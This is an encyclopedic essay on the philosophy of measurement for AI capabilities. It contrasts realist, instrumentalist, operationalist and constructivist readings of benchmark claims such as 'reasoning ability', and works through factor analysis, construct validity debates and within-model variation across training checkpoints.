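# Realism versus instrumentalism about latent AI capabilities

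## What the dispute is about

Realism and instrumentalism about latent AI capabilities are rival views of what a phrase such as "reasoning ability" refers to when applied to an AI model. The ability is latent in the sense that people can't observe it directly and must infer it from the model's answers. Developers make this inference in announcements, and regulators now rely on it in law. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) quotes Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and evaluators may use benchmarks to decide whether it has them.

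The dispute is about claims such as "model A reasons better than model B". Google made one when it announced its language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic patterns, and Google described this as "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", its predecessor, which scored 31.1% according to The Decoder. One can accept both scores and still wonder what the word "reasoning" adds to them.

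### Four readings of one claim

A realist takes the sentence literally. On this view, reasoning ability is a property that each model would have even if nobody had ever written a test. The newer model has more of it, and this helps cause its higher score. The claim could therefore be false even if both scores are correct, for instance if the newer model's training data included similar puzzles.

An instrumentalist treats "reasons better" as a tool for summarizing some of a newer model's results and predicting that it will also do better on other tasks of the same kind. The phrase is a good one if those predictions come true. An instrumentalist does not need to decide whether it corresponds to anything inside the model.

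Operationalists think this question doesn't arise, because they define reasoning ability as whatever the test measures. On their view, the sentence means that 3.1 Pro scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, and a different benchmark would define a different ability.

Constructivists hold that people made the category "reasoning" by grouping behaviours that interested them, and that it need not exist apart from their measurements and theories. Claims about it can still be well or badly supported. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends a similar view for language models, as a middle way between realism and pure pragmatism. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to neighbouring constructs such as memory, and to tasks such as continuing a number sequence. The term can be used without assuming that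 it names a property inside the model.

The list of positions comes from the philosophy of psychological testing. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) class operationalism as a strict kind of constructivism and instrumentalism as its close relative, and argue that only realism fits the statistical models that testers use. An example from Roitblat's *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024) shows how the positions differ. Two people pass the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. An operationalist has to credit both with the same ability. A realist says that only one of them knows the law and that the exam failed to detect the difference. An instrumentalist can reach much the same verdict, because the memoriser will fail on unfamiliar cases, so "knows the law" predicts that person's performance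 poorly.

Few people hold one of these positions in pure form. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, which is operationalism in practice, whatever view the researchers would profess. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, wants evaluators to do better and uses mazes as an example. An evaluator can report the percentage of mazes that a system solved, or the largest size of maze that it solves reliably. Adding easy mazes to the test raises the percentage but should not change the size limit. Burden uses realist language in describing capabilities as latent factors that cause differences in test performance, but justifies this approach by its value for prediction and warns against confusing the map with the territory. A person can also take different views of different capability constructs, which are capabilities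 as evaluators name and theorise them, whether or not anything in a model corresponds to them. For example, one could be a realist about skill at addition and an instrumentalist about general intelligence.

### From a table of scores to a latent variable

All four camps work from the same evidence, which is how models score on benchmarks. A benchmark is a curated set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The scores of many models on many benchmarks form a score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The matrix in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In practice, these matrices have missing scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes one in which the older benchmarks lack scores for recent models and the newer benchmarks lack scores for early ones.

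Models that do well in one column tend to do well in the others. Charles Spearman met the same pattern in human intelligence tests, and in 1904 he proposed to explain it by a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that a statistical model introduces to account for the pattern among observed scores. In its simplest form the model is

x_j = λ_j θ + e_j

Here x_j is a model's score on benchmark j, rescaled so that all models' scores on that benchmark have mean 0 and variance 1. The latent variable θ (theta) is a single number for each AI model that stays the same across benchmarks, and it also has mean 0 and variance 1. The factor loading λ_j (lambda) measures how strongly the score depends on θ. If θ rises by one standard deviation, the expected score on benchmark j rises by λ_j standard deviations. The term e_j covers everything else that affects the score, such as question format,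 errors in the answer key, or luck. It has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with θ.

The most important assumption is that, once θ is fixed, the scores are independent of one another. Psychometricians call this local independence. Models with the same θ will still have different scores because of the e terms, but a model that does unexpectedly well on one benchmark is no more likely than the others to do well on the next. The assumption would fail if, for example, the questions of two benchmarks had leaked onto the same website. Models trained on that website would do better than expected on both, and θ would no longer account for all of the correlation between the two sets of scores.

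Given these assumptions, the correlation between any two benchmarks follows in a few lines. Because the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of the product x_i x_j over all the models. Multiplied out, the product is

λ_i λ_j θ² + λ_i θ e_j + λ_j θ e_i + e_i e_j

The average of θ² is the variance of θ, which is 1. The two middle terms average zero because the errors do not correlate with θ, and the last averages zero by local independence. This leaves λ_i λ_j, the product of the two loadings.

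Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. An analyst with real data sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, so that loading is 0.9. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. A fourth benchmark raises the number of correlations to six but the number of loadings only to four, so with four or more benchmarks the data can contradict the model.

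Researchers now apply these methods to AI with little change. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the multi-factor model, R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where R is the table of correlations, Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ is a table of the variances unique to each indicator (an observed score used to infer a latent variable). Local independence here requires every off-diagonal entry of Ψ to be zero. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares the one-factor model, applied to individual test questions, with a baseline in which every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, and calls that baseline the naive assumption of many leaderboards.

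### A source of the scores or a summary of them

People confuse principal component analysis with factor analysis, which looks similar and often gives similar output. Principal component analysis finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the columns of benchmark scores vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the first principal component, and any score matrix with some variation has one. The method doesn't start from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. Factor analysis assumes that an unobserved source affects several columns at once, and it divides each column's variance into a part that comes from the source and a part specific to that benchmark.

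The three invented benchmarks show the difference in numbers.

| Factor loading | Variance from the shared source | Variance of its own | Correlation with the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The shared source accounts for 65% of the total variance, while the first component accounts for 76%. The component accounts for more because it is a sum of the scores, so it includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. The difference is largest for the benchmark most weakly related to the source, which has a loading of 0.7 on the source but a correlation of 0.83 with the component.

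That makes components well suited to compressing data or forecasting with it. Kearns notes that the studies which fitted factor models to benchmark scores mostly wanted to explain them, whereas Ruan and colleagues, who used principal components in 2024, wanted to predict scores on further tasks. Problems arise when someone computes a component as a summary of scores and then describes it as their cause. Borsboom's example, in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), is the "Big Five" personality traits. Researchers ran principal component analyses on personality tests, repeatedly found five components, and described them as biologically based tendencies with causal force. When McCrae and colleagues fitted a five-factor model in 1996, to tests designed around the five components, the data did not support it, and they concluded that the fitting technique was at fault. Borsboom thinks the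 mistake was interpreting the components as causes, because a principal component is computed from test scores and can't cause them, just as the total on a bill can't cause the items. The "G-factor" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is defined as a first principal component, so the same caution applies to it.

Psychometricians distinguish reflective models, in which the construct produces the scores, from formative models, in which the scores make up the construct. Borsboom and colleagues use dominance as an example of a reflective construct, since a dominant person agrees with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. Socioeconomic status is formative, since a pay rise increases someone's status but a higher status score doesn't cause a pay rise. If a developer trains an AI model on the answers to one benchmark, its leaderboard average rises because the average is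 made up of the scores, but on the reflective view its reasoning ability may not have changed at all. Realism fits with reflective models, and the other three positions fit more easily with formative ones, but using a particular statistical technique doesn't commit a researcher to any position. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for example, uses factor analysis with tasks as the test items and language models as the respondents, but describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

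### The dispute in 1948

Psychologists were arguing about this long before language models existed. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that their colleagues used the term "intervening variable" for two sorts of concept, and proposed to keep it for concepts that merely summarise observations. Electrical resistance is one such concept, because stating a wire's resistance just says how much current a given voltage will produce in it. They proposed the term "hypothetical construct" for concepts that suppose something unobserved, such as the concept of an electron.

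A statement about an intervening variable is true if the observed laws hold, whereas a statement about a hypothetical construct requires both that the laws hold and that something more is true. For example, the kinetic theory of gases implies that pressure times volume stays constant at a given temperature, but that law does not imply that gases consist of small particles. MacCorquodale and Meehl borrow the phrase "surplus meaning" for this extra content. Their chief example from psychology is Clark Hull's "habit strength", a product of four functions of things an experimenter can measure, such as the number of rewards and the delay before each. Habit strength exists if the equation is right and the term is only a name for that product. But if Hull also means a state of the nervous system, his theory could be false even if every equation is correct.

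"Reasoning ability" can be shorthand for performance on reasoning tests or a name for something that causes it. Roitblat, who applies the 1948 distinction to language models, finds both uses in a single article on machine reasoning. He argues that if reasoning just is performance on reasoning tests, it cannot explain that performance, any more than resistance explains a drop in voltage. MacCorquodale and Meehl had found a similar shift in psychoanalytic writing, where libido is introduced as a name for a set of sexual needs but some pages later flows, meets dams and turns into anxiety, although the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose own concepts they judged almost free of hypothetical constructs, warned more bluntly that anyone who forms the noun "ability" from the adjective "able" is in trouble, a remark that *Latent variables* (Borsboom,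 2009) uses as an epigraph.

They accepted hypothetical constructs but held them to a stricter standard than intervening variables. Both have to be convenient, but a hypothetical construct should also be compatible with what scientists know at the next lower level of explanation, which for psychology meant the nervous system. They did not want to argue about ultimate reality. If a construct exists, it exists in the ordinary sense in which Singapore exists, and a realist about machine reasoning needs to claim no more than that.

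### What is different about AI models

For a language model, the next lower level is the network itself, including its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can read, copy or change any of them, whereas psychologists in 1948 had to wait for advances in neurophysiology.

Because a language model can be copied, researchers can run an experiment on it that they can't run on a person. Suppose a tester says that John has a 70% chance of solving a certain problem. Checking this for John himself, rather than for people like him, would require giving him the problem many times and wiping his memory after each attempt, which test theorists have called "intermediate brainwashing". Borsboom and colleagues regard the assumption behind statements like the tester's as untestable in people. With a language model the experiment is routine, because every run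 can start from the same weights and an empty conversation. Researchers can also disable part of a network, or train it further, and see which scores change.

It is less clear whether this access helps the realist. Freiesleben considers realism hard to defend for language models and is unimpressed so far by the study of their internals, which has mainly identified mechanisms for narrow matters (the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, addition) and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Roitblat goes further and would want extraordinary evidence before crediting these systems with any cognitive process, because we know how engineers built them, as predictors of the next word. That argument proves less than it seems to, because knowing the procedure that set the weights is different from knowing what the weights compute. If we could infer the second from the first, we would have little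 need to study the internals.

Factor analysis is harder to justify in AI than in psychology. It describes differences within a population, and Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the required sense, because companies may release only the models that test well, models are replaced quickly, and size affects nearly every score, so a supposed ability may be a stand-in for the number of parameters. Access to the weights would help expose that mistake, but it might not end the dispute. Even with a complete account of how a model solves its problems, someone would have to judge whether the mechanism is what people meant by "reasoning", and it is not obvious whether they would be discovering something about the model or deciding how to use the word.

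## Must a capability exist before a test can measure it?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a causal theory of validity for psychological tests, on which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A kitchen scale meets the same standard for weight, because things have weights and heavier things push the pointer further.

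On the causal theory, ARC-AGI-2 measures reasoning only if AI models differ in their ability to reason and those differences help cause the differences in their scores. If there is no such ability, the benchmark can't measure it, however useful the scores are. The benchmark also fails to measure reasoning if the ability exists but the scores depend on something else, such as familiarity with the puzzles.

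Evaluators usually treat construct validity as the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. But in his 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom argues that a test either measures the right attribute or doesn't, and that how well it measures is a separate question. Oddly, this means that if reasoning is real and causes only 1% of the variation in a benchmark's scores, while the answer format causes the other 99%, the benchmark is still a valid test of reasoning, though a very poor one. Borsboom also separates validity, a property of a test, from validation, the research people do to find out whether a test has that property. People can therefore agree on what validity is and disagree about what evidence would establish it.

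Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had earlier taken a looser view in *Validity and Truth*, arguing that whether IQ scores measure intelligence depends on what "measure" means, and that neither logic nor evidence forces a choice among the theories of measurement. In classical test theory, for example, a test-taker's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If reasoning ability is just the true score, every benchmark measures it perfectly, but each benchmark measures a different ability. Borsboom withdrew the paper's conclusion in his dissertation, where he also writes that he can't understand how anyone could ask whether a test really measures intelligence if nothing in reality corresponds to intelligence. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, starts from a "minimal causal condition" that both critics and defenders of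 psychological measurement are likely to accept.

### Four arguments for realism

The case for the first half of the theory, that the attribute must exist, comes from the 2003 paper on latent variables. Borsboom and colleagues point out that people use "latent variable" for two different things, the symbol θ in the equations and a number that analysts calculate from the scores, usually as a weighted sum. Analysts treat this number as an estimate. People who give an IQ test want to estimate something about the person taking it, not the symbol θ, so they need a view about what that something is.

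An invented example will help test their arguments. It uses the three benchmarks from the previous section, with factor loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two AI models whose scores are given in standard deviations above the mean.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Plain average | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

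If θ and the errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of θ gives each benchmark a weight proportional to λ / (1 − λ²), its loading divided by the variance unique to that benchmark. Here the weights are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.17, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.35.

Model A has the higher estimate, but the gap is small compared with the standard errors, and the same formulas give a 42% chance that B really has the higher θ. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this percentage makes sense only if there is a fact about which model is higher. They quote the test theorist Samuel Messick, "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist," which means here that people can be wrong about a model's θ only if the model has a true θ.

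An instrumentalist can agree that there is a fact about whether A or B should rank first, and say that this fact concerns behaviour. If B would score higher than A over a thousand more benchmarks of the same kind, then ranking A first was a mistake. The argument from error therefore shows that there is something evaluators can be wrong about, but not that it causes the scores, since it might be a long-run pattern in them.

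Borsboom and colleagues make a similar argument about estimation. If there is no true value of θ for model A, they say, analysts should say they are determining θ rather than estimating it. Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid the assumption of a true value. A Bayesian starts with a prior that spreads a total probability of exactly 1 over the possible values of θ, and so is certain from the start that one of them is correct.

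However, people can estimate quantities that nobody considers causes. For example, an analyst with scores for a sample of AI models might estimate the weights that the first principal component would have if the data covered every model ever released. The estimate can be wrong, even though the component is only a summary of scores. Estimation requires a well-defined target, but that target does not have to be a cause.

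The third argument is stronger, but it applies only to operationalism, the view that every test defines its own ability. On this view, questions a and b define one ability and questions b and c define another, so an operationalist can't state the hypothesis that all three questions measure a single ability. Operationalists also can't make sense of adaptive testing, in which a computer gives harder questions to test-takers who are doing well and easier ones to those doing badly, then places everyone on one scale. If an evaluator tests a small language model on easy maths questions and a large one on hard ones, and each set of questions defines its own ability, comparing the results is like comparing a height with a weight.

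The same problem arises when a benchmark's maintainers correct mistakes in the answer key. Most people would say that the benchmark now measures the same ability more accurately, but a strict operationalist has to say that it measures a new one. Borsboom and colleagues seem right to conclude that operationalism is incompatible with latent variable models. This argument doesn't apply to instrumentalists, because they can use one variable for both sets of maths questions as long as it predicts well.

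Borsboom and colleagues challenge instrumentalism by asking where the weights come from. In the example, the factor weights put model A ahead, but a plain average puts B ahead by 0.60 to 0.40. A realist can defend the factor weights on the grounds that benchmark 1 is the best evidence about θ, since it depends most on θ and has the least variance of its own. Someone who sees the factor model as only a way to compress data lacks this reason to use its weights.

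But an instrumentalist can get weights without a factor model. A company that needs a model for customer support can collect results on support tasks and choose the weights that best predict them. A company that needs a coding assistant will end up with different weights. Instrumentalists can accept this, because they never claimed that one number would serve every purpose. The 2003 paper describes a similar procedure for socioeconomic status, in which researchers might weight income, education and neighbourhood by how well they predict health. So the argument works only against people who take their weights from a factor model while denying that the model describes anything.

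Borsboom and colleagues say they have shown that realism is the natural interpretation of what analysts do with latent variables. They don't claim to have ruled out every alternative, and they leave it to constructivists to propose one.

### Coins that fit the model

Even if latent variable models presuppose that something exists, fitting one to data doesn't prove that it does. Borsboom and colleagues make this point themselves, with an example from Wood (1978). If people toss several coins each, and we score heads as correct answers and tails as wrong ones, the results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, even though nobody has an ability to toss heads.

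In the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the model gives a probability of one half, so it can fit the coins by assigning everyone the same ability and giving every coin a difficulty equal to that ability.

Something similar would happen if a large group of language models guessed at random on a benchmark of 100 questions with four options each. The Rasch model would fit, with every language model's ability 1.1 units below the difficulty of every question, which gives a 25% chance of a correct answer. About 95% of the language models would score between 17 and 33, and one would top the leaderboard. An evaluator could easily catch the mistake by giving them a second set of questions, which would completely change the ranking, but the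 Rasch model's good fit alone would not reveal it.

Borsboom and colleagues still count model fit as evidence for a latent variable, but they acknowledge that a risk of circularity weakens it, because analysts can usually identify the variable only through the scores it is supposed to explain. They also limit the causal claim to differences between test-takers, not what goes on inside any one of them.

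### Testing a hypothesis without believing it

Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, accepts that realist commitments pervade psychological measurement but thinks that psychologists can often work with weaker ones. Peterson (2017) explains in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* that Hood distinguishes believing that a latent variable exists from believing that evidence could in principle justify the hypothesis that it exists.

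An evaluator can reasonably test a one-factor model against benchmark scores without yet having an opinion on whether a general ability is real. But the evaluator must think the result could count in favour of the hypothesis that it is, because otherwise there would be no reason to run the test. Hood calls this position methodological realism. He makes an exception for estimating a particular test-taker's ability, which he thinks is pointless unless one believes that the ability exists.

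Peterson thinks that even methodological realism is too strong. Following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, he argues that researchers who accept a model need only believe that it agrees with the observations (empirical adequacy). They can also estimate an ability while believing only that it might exist. His main evidence is a questionnaire about psychological needs at work, with a sample of 1,200. One rule for selecting questions keeps all twelve and another keeps only six, and each gives a model with three factors: competence, relatedness and autonomy. Both models fit the data, scoring 0.946 and 0.998 on one common index where 0.9 or more is acceptable. Peterson thinks the models cannot both be true, so if good fit justified believing a model, researchers would be justified in believing that the six-question model is both true and false.

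This example is weaker than it looks. If the twelve-question model is true, and each question depends on just one of the three factors, then deleting six questions leaves a smaller model that is also true. The same would hold if an evaluator explained twelve benchmarks by three abilities and then dropped half the benchmarks. The two models conflict only if the questions define the factors. Peterson says they do, but a realist would deny it. The contradiction also depends on a strict notion of justification, in which sufficient reasons guarantee truth. If good fit only makes a model more probable, it can support two rival models at once.

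Peterson's broader point survives these objections, since people can test a model and use it without believing that it is true. Borsboom and colleagues had considered replacing truth with fit in this way and thought that it had a strange consequence. Two statistical models might fit any data equally well, even though one has a single general ability and the other has two correlated abilities, reasoning and knowledge. If "true" only means "fits", assuming that the first is true is the same as assuming that the second is. An analyst could then estimate the correlation between reasoning and knowledge while assuming that there is only one ability. This should bother anyone who wants the correlation to be a discovery about AI models, though, as Borsboom and colleagues admit, it need not bother someone who never thought the abilities were real.

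### Judging the use of a score

Most people who consult a benchmark want to know whether they can rely on the score for some purpose. Michael Kane, building on Messick's work, made this the central question about validity. As Freiesleben describes it, Kane asks whether evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score, without first asking whether the score reflects a real attribute.

One of Freiesleben's examples is using a reasoning score to choose a language model for filling in tax forms. On Kane's approach, the buyer would want evidence that the test questions are a fair sample of the relevant tasks and that models with higher reasoning scores fill in forms better. With this evidence, the buyer could reasonably use the score even if nobody had settled whether reasoning exists.

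Borsboom could accept all of this as advice about when to use a test, but he would say that the buyer still knows only what the scores predict, not what they measure. Freiesleben similarly complains that Kane's approach gives evaluators little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is supposed to be. Kane himself thought that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting theory. The problem is less pressing for narrow constructs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), for example, apply an approach like Kane's to weather forecasting, where people can compare each forecast with the weather.

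### A place in a network

The theory Kane had in mind is a nomological network, a term Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used in the 1955 paper that introduced construct validity. It is a set of lawlike relations that connect constructs to one another and to observable things. These relations give a construct its meaning, as in Freiesleben's account of "reasoning". A test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

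Freiesleben wants evaluators to draw up such a network before they write a benchmark. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general factor at the top. Reasoning, one of the broad capabilities, covers tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and solving logical syllogisms. Evaluators would build a benchmark for each task, check that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Then they would compare scores across many AI models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, and should be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. The second prediction is demanding for language models, because their benchmark scores correlate with one another.

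When a prediction fails, the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Some studies suggest that language models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory scores, which is not what the human theory predicts. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them carefully. He cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025) as evidence that many pick up capabilities other than the one they are meant to measure.

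Freiesleben objects that the causal theory requires more than anyone can currently show about language models. He does not see what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He thinks that realists have the burden of proof and that the narrow mechanisms found so far do not meet it. A realist could respond that we should stop claiming to measure reasoning in language models until someone shows that it exists. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because people find capability terms useful for describing and predicting what models do.

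He also considers a weaker realism that identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. The capability then certainly exists, but it cannot play the causal role that Borsboom's theory requires, because a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks does not cause its behaviour on theory-of-mind tasks (which involve working out what someone else believes). This leaves only statistical relations among behaviours, which are close to a nomological network.

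### What correlations leave open

Borsboom replies that a network of correlations doesn't determine what a term refers to. At weather stations up the side of a mountain, for example, temperature and air pressure both fall with height, so a barometer's readings will correlate with snow cover, tree growth and almost everything else that temperature correlates with. Judged by its place in the network, the barometer is a good thermometer, but it doesn't measure temperature. Borsboom observes that if measurement is only correlation, everything measures everything else to some extent, and every test is valid. He also thinks psychologists' theories are too vague to single out one attribute, and calls them "nomological sketchwork".

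For language models, size could play the role of air pressure. Size affects nearly every benchmark score, so a score that depended only on size might have most of the correlations that the network predicts for reasoning.

Freiesleben gives two answers. The first is that psychologists' networks were sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas evaluators can easily run the same language model on many more benchmarks. This helps, because each added relation is another chance to tell reasoning apart from size. He also cites research suggesting that people can characterise terms by their relations to other terms. This helps less, because a term such as "unicorn" can have clear relations to other words without referring to anything that exists.

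He does not claim that the correlations prove a cause exists. If reasoning has a real causal structure, it should produce correlations of the right kind, so finding them is at least a necessary step. Even if it has no such structure, he thinks the correlations give people some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. That position is reasonable, but an instrumentalist could say the same, and taking it means giving up the claim that benchmarks measure reasoning in Borsboom's sense.

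The difference matters when circumstances change. If someone lights a stove in one of the weather stations, the temperature rises but the barometer reading stays the same. Similarly, a benchmark that mostly tracks size would mislead people about a small model that its developers had trained intensively to reason. To find out which property a test responds to, researchers have to change one property while holding the other fixed. Borsboom regards such experimental control as the strongest possible evidence that a test is valid, although he doesn't think measurement requires it. It is rarely available in psychology.

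## Differences between models and causes inside one model

The realism that Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2003 is narrow. They argue that a factor found by comparing people can explain why people's scores differ, but does not show that the same variable operates within any one person. If the same is true of AI, a factor drawn from a leaderboard could help explain why model A outscores model B without explaining anything about what happens when model A answers a question.

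### Einstein and the fruit fly

Their example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence, which treats intelligence as a cause acting inside Einstein. They argue that a factor model can't support this claim, because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and the model gives each person a single fixed value of θ.

Borsboom and colleagues think the possible reply that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent is a claim about other people. Nobody has observed a less intelligent Einstein, so all the evidence comes from people like their imaginary John, who is less intelligent and scores lower. Similarly, we can agree that Einstein would have failed the test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly, but only because of what we know about fruit flies.

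Differences in height between people are a good guide to what would happen if one of them became taller, because making someone taller has the same effect as replacing him with a taller person. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, for example, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and the factor model doesn't assume it.

They also describe how Einstein might continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries some rules in working memory, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence isn't one of the steps. This argument is less convincing, because a corner-by-corner description of a car's lap wouldn't mention horsepower either, and a more powerful engine would still make the lap faster. Their claim that θ need not stand for the same process in everyone is more convincing. Two equally intelligent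 people may fail the same question, one because he forgets the patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

### Local homogeneity

In 1993, Ellis and Van den Wollenberg named the missing assumption "local homogeneity". It means that the statistical model that holds for the population also holds, in the same form, for each person in it. The earlier claim, for example, was that John has a 70% chance of solving a certain problem. Perhaps everyone at his level of intelligence has that chance, or perhaps 70% of them are certain to solve it and the rest are certain to fail. A single round of testing gives the same results either way, but the claim is true of John himself only in the first case.

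Peter Molenaar's simulations show how badly the assumption can fail. *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008) describes two of them. In the first, Molenaar simulated people whose scores varied over time, each with one to four factors. When he compared these people with one another, as an ordinary study would, a single factor fitted the differences between them, even though most of them had more than one factor. In the second, he also estimated each person's factor scores twice, once from the comparison between people and once from that person's own scores over time. The two sets of estimates correlated weakly, and in some cases negatively.

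Simulations show only what can happen, but Borsboom and colleagues also cite evidence from real people. In a 1998 study, Borkenau and Ostendorf found that the structure of individuals' personalities over time differed substantially from the five factors found in differences between people.

Two abilities can even be positively correlated across models when training that improves one makes the other worse within each model. Suppose that models A, B and C score 20, 50 and 80 on a maths benchmark and 30, 60 and 90 on a test of factual recall, so the correlation across models is perfect. Their developers then train each model further on maths, and each gains 6 points on maths but loses 4 on recall. The correlation across models is still perfect. Someone who used it to predict the effect of the training would have expected recall to rise by 6 points.

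Borsboom and colleagues sort constructs into three types, according to what analysts would find if they tested one person repeatedly.

| Type of construct | Structure within one person | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Locally homogeneous | The same as between people | Mood or arousal |
| Locally heterogeneous | Differs from person to person | Distress, if it has one dimension in some people and several in others |
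| Locally irrelevant | None, because the trait hardly varies | A stable personality trait |

They expect locally homogeneous constructs to be rare in psychology, and find it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say which type most of their constructs belong to. They think a locally irrelevant construct can still be real, but as a property of the population, not of its individual members.

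### Can something be a cause only between people?

Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause in a population without being a cause within someone. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) describes the argument and replies to it. Weinberger uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Weinberger reasons that a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and therefore in at least one person. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores must then accept that if we changed John's intelligence, his scores would change as the factor model predicts. Only locally homogeneous constructs would meet this condition.

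Borsboom replies that θ only measures where someone stands relative to everyone else. If John's θ is 1, 84% of people are below him. We could reduce his θ to 0 by making him less intelligent, or by making everyone else more intelligent until the population average reaches his level. In the second case, his standardised test scores would fall as the model predicts, although John had not changed. In the same way, Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster.

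Something similar can happen on a leaderboard. A language model's θ of 1 at release will drop to 0 once newer models have raised the average by one standard deviation, even though its weights haven't changed.

Borsboom's reply shows that a purely between-people cause is logically possible, but this is a weak form of realism. The old language model can still solve exactly the questions it could solve before. Borsboom doesn't find the interpretation plausible or desirable, and says it fits poorly with research on the genes for intelligence or the effect of antidepressants on depression. A developer who says a new training method improved a model's reasoning also means that the model changed, not that its competitors got worse. For such claims, Weinberger seems right to demand a cause within the individual.

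Hood agrees with Borsboom that the general factor of intelligence does not act inside a person, and argues that it makes sense only as a relation between people. He borrows a comparison with Chile, where knowing a city's latitude is nearly enough to locate it. Latitude as a dimension doesn't cause anything, though being at a particular latitude might. Similarly, a general factor describes the main way in which people differ, but not what being high or low on it consists of.

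Hood rejects the claim that a constant can't be a cause. Something that never varies may still have effects, as when a beam that never moves holds up a roof, but those effects are hard to detect. To detect the effect of intelligence, he considers giving one of two matched people a drug that lowers it. It is hard to find two people who are alike in every way that matters, but a language model can be copied exactly. Hood's other worry, about how to interpret a drop in test scores, still applies to models. The drug might have reduced the ability itself, stopped it from affecting the answers, or damaged some skill specific to the test.

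### What would count as variation within a model

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in its 156 models' scores, and calls this strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. But the factor describes how the models differ from one another. Each model contributes one row of scores, and correlations can't be computed from a single row. Researchers can study the structure within a model only if its scores vary while it remains, in some sense, the same model.

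**Training checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so testing a series of them shows how one model changes as it trains. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports results for 54 checkpoints from one training run. Every benchmark improved over the run, so a factor analysis of the checkpoints would probably find a large general factor. That would be weak evidence of a shared underlying ability, because measures that all rise over time are correlated even when they are as different as a child's shoe size and vocabulary.

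The timing of the improvements is more informative. *ICLEval* (2024) examined checkpoints of three models and found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, grew quickly over roughly the first 200 billion tokens of training text and then almost stopped, while factual knowledge kept growing. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), Pythia-2.8B scored 0% on a logical deduction task through training step 10,000, then 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. If all the scores depended linearly on a single ability, they should rise together. But a single ability could also produce uneven timing if some tests are too hard to show early progress or too easy to show late progress, so these results don't settle whether one ability explains the scores.

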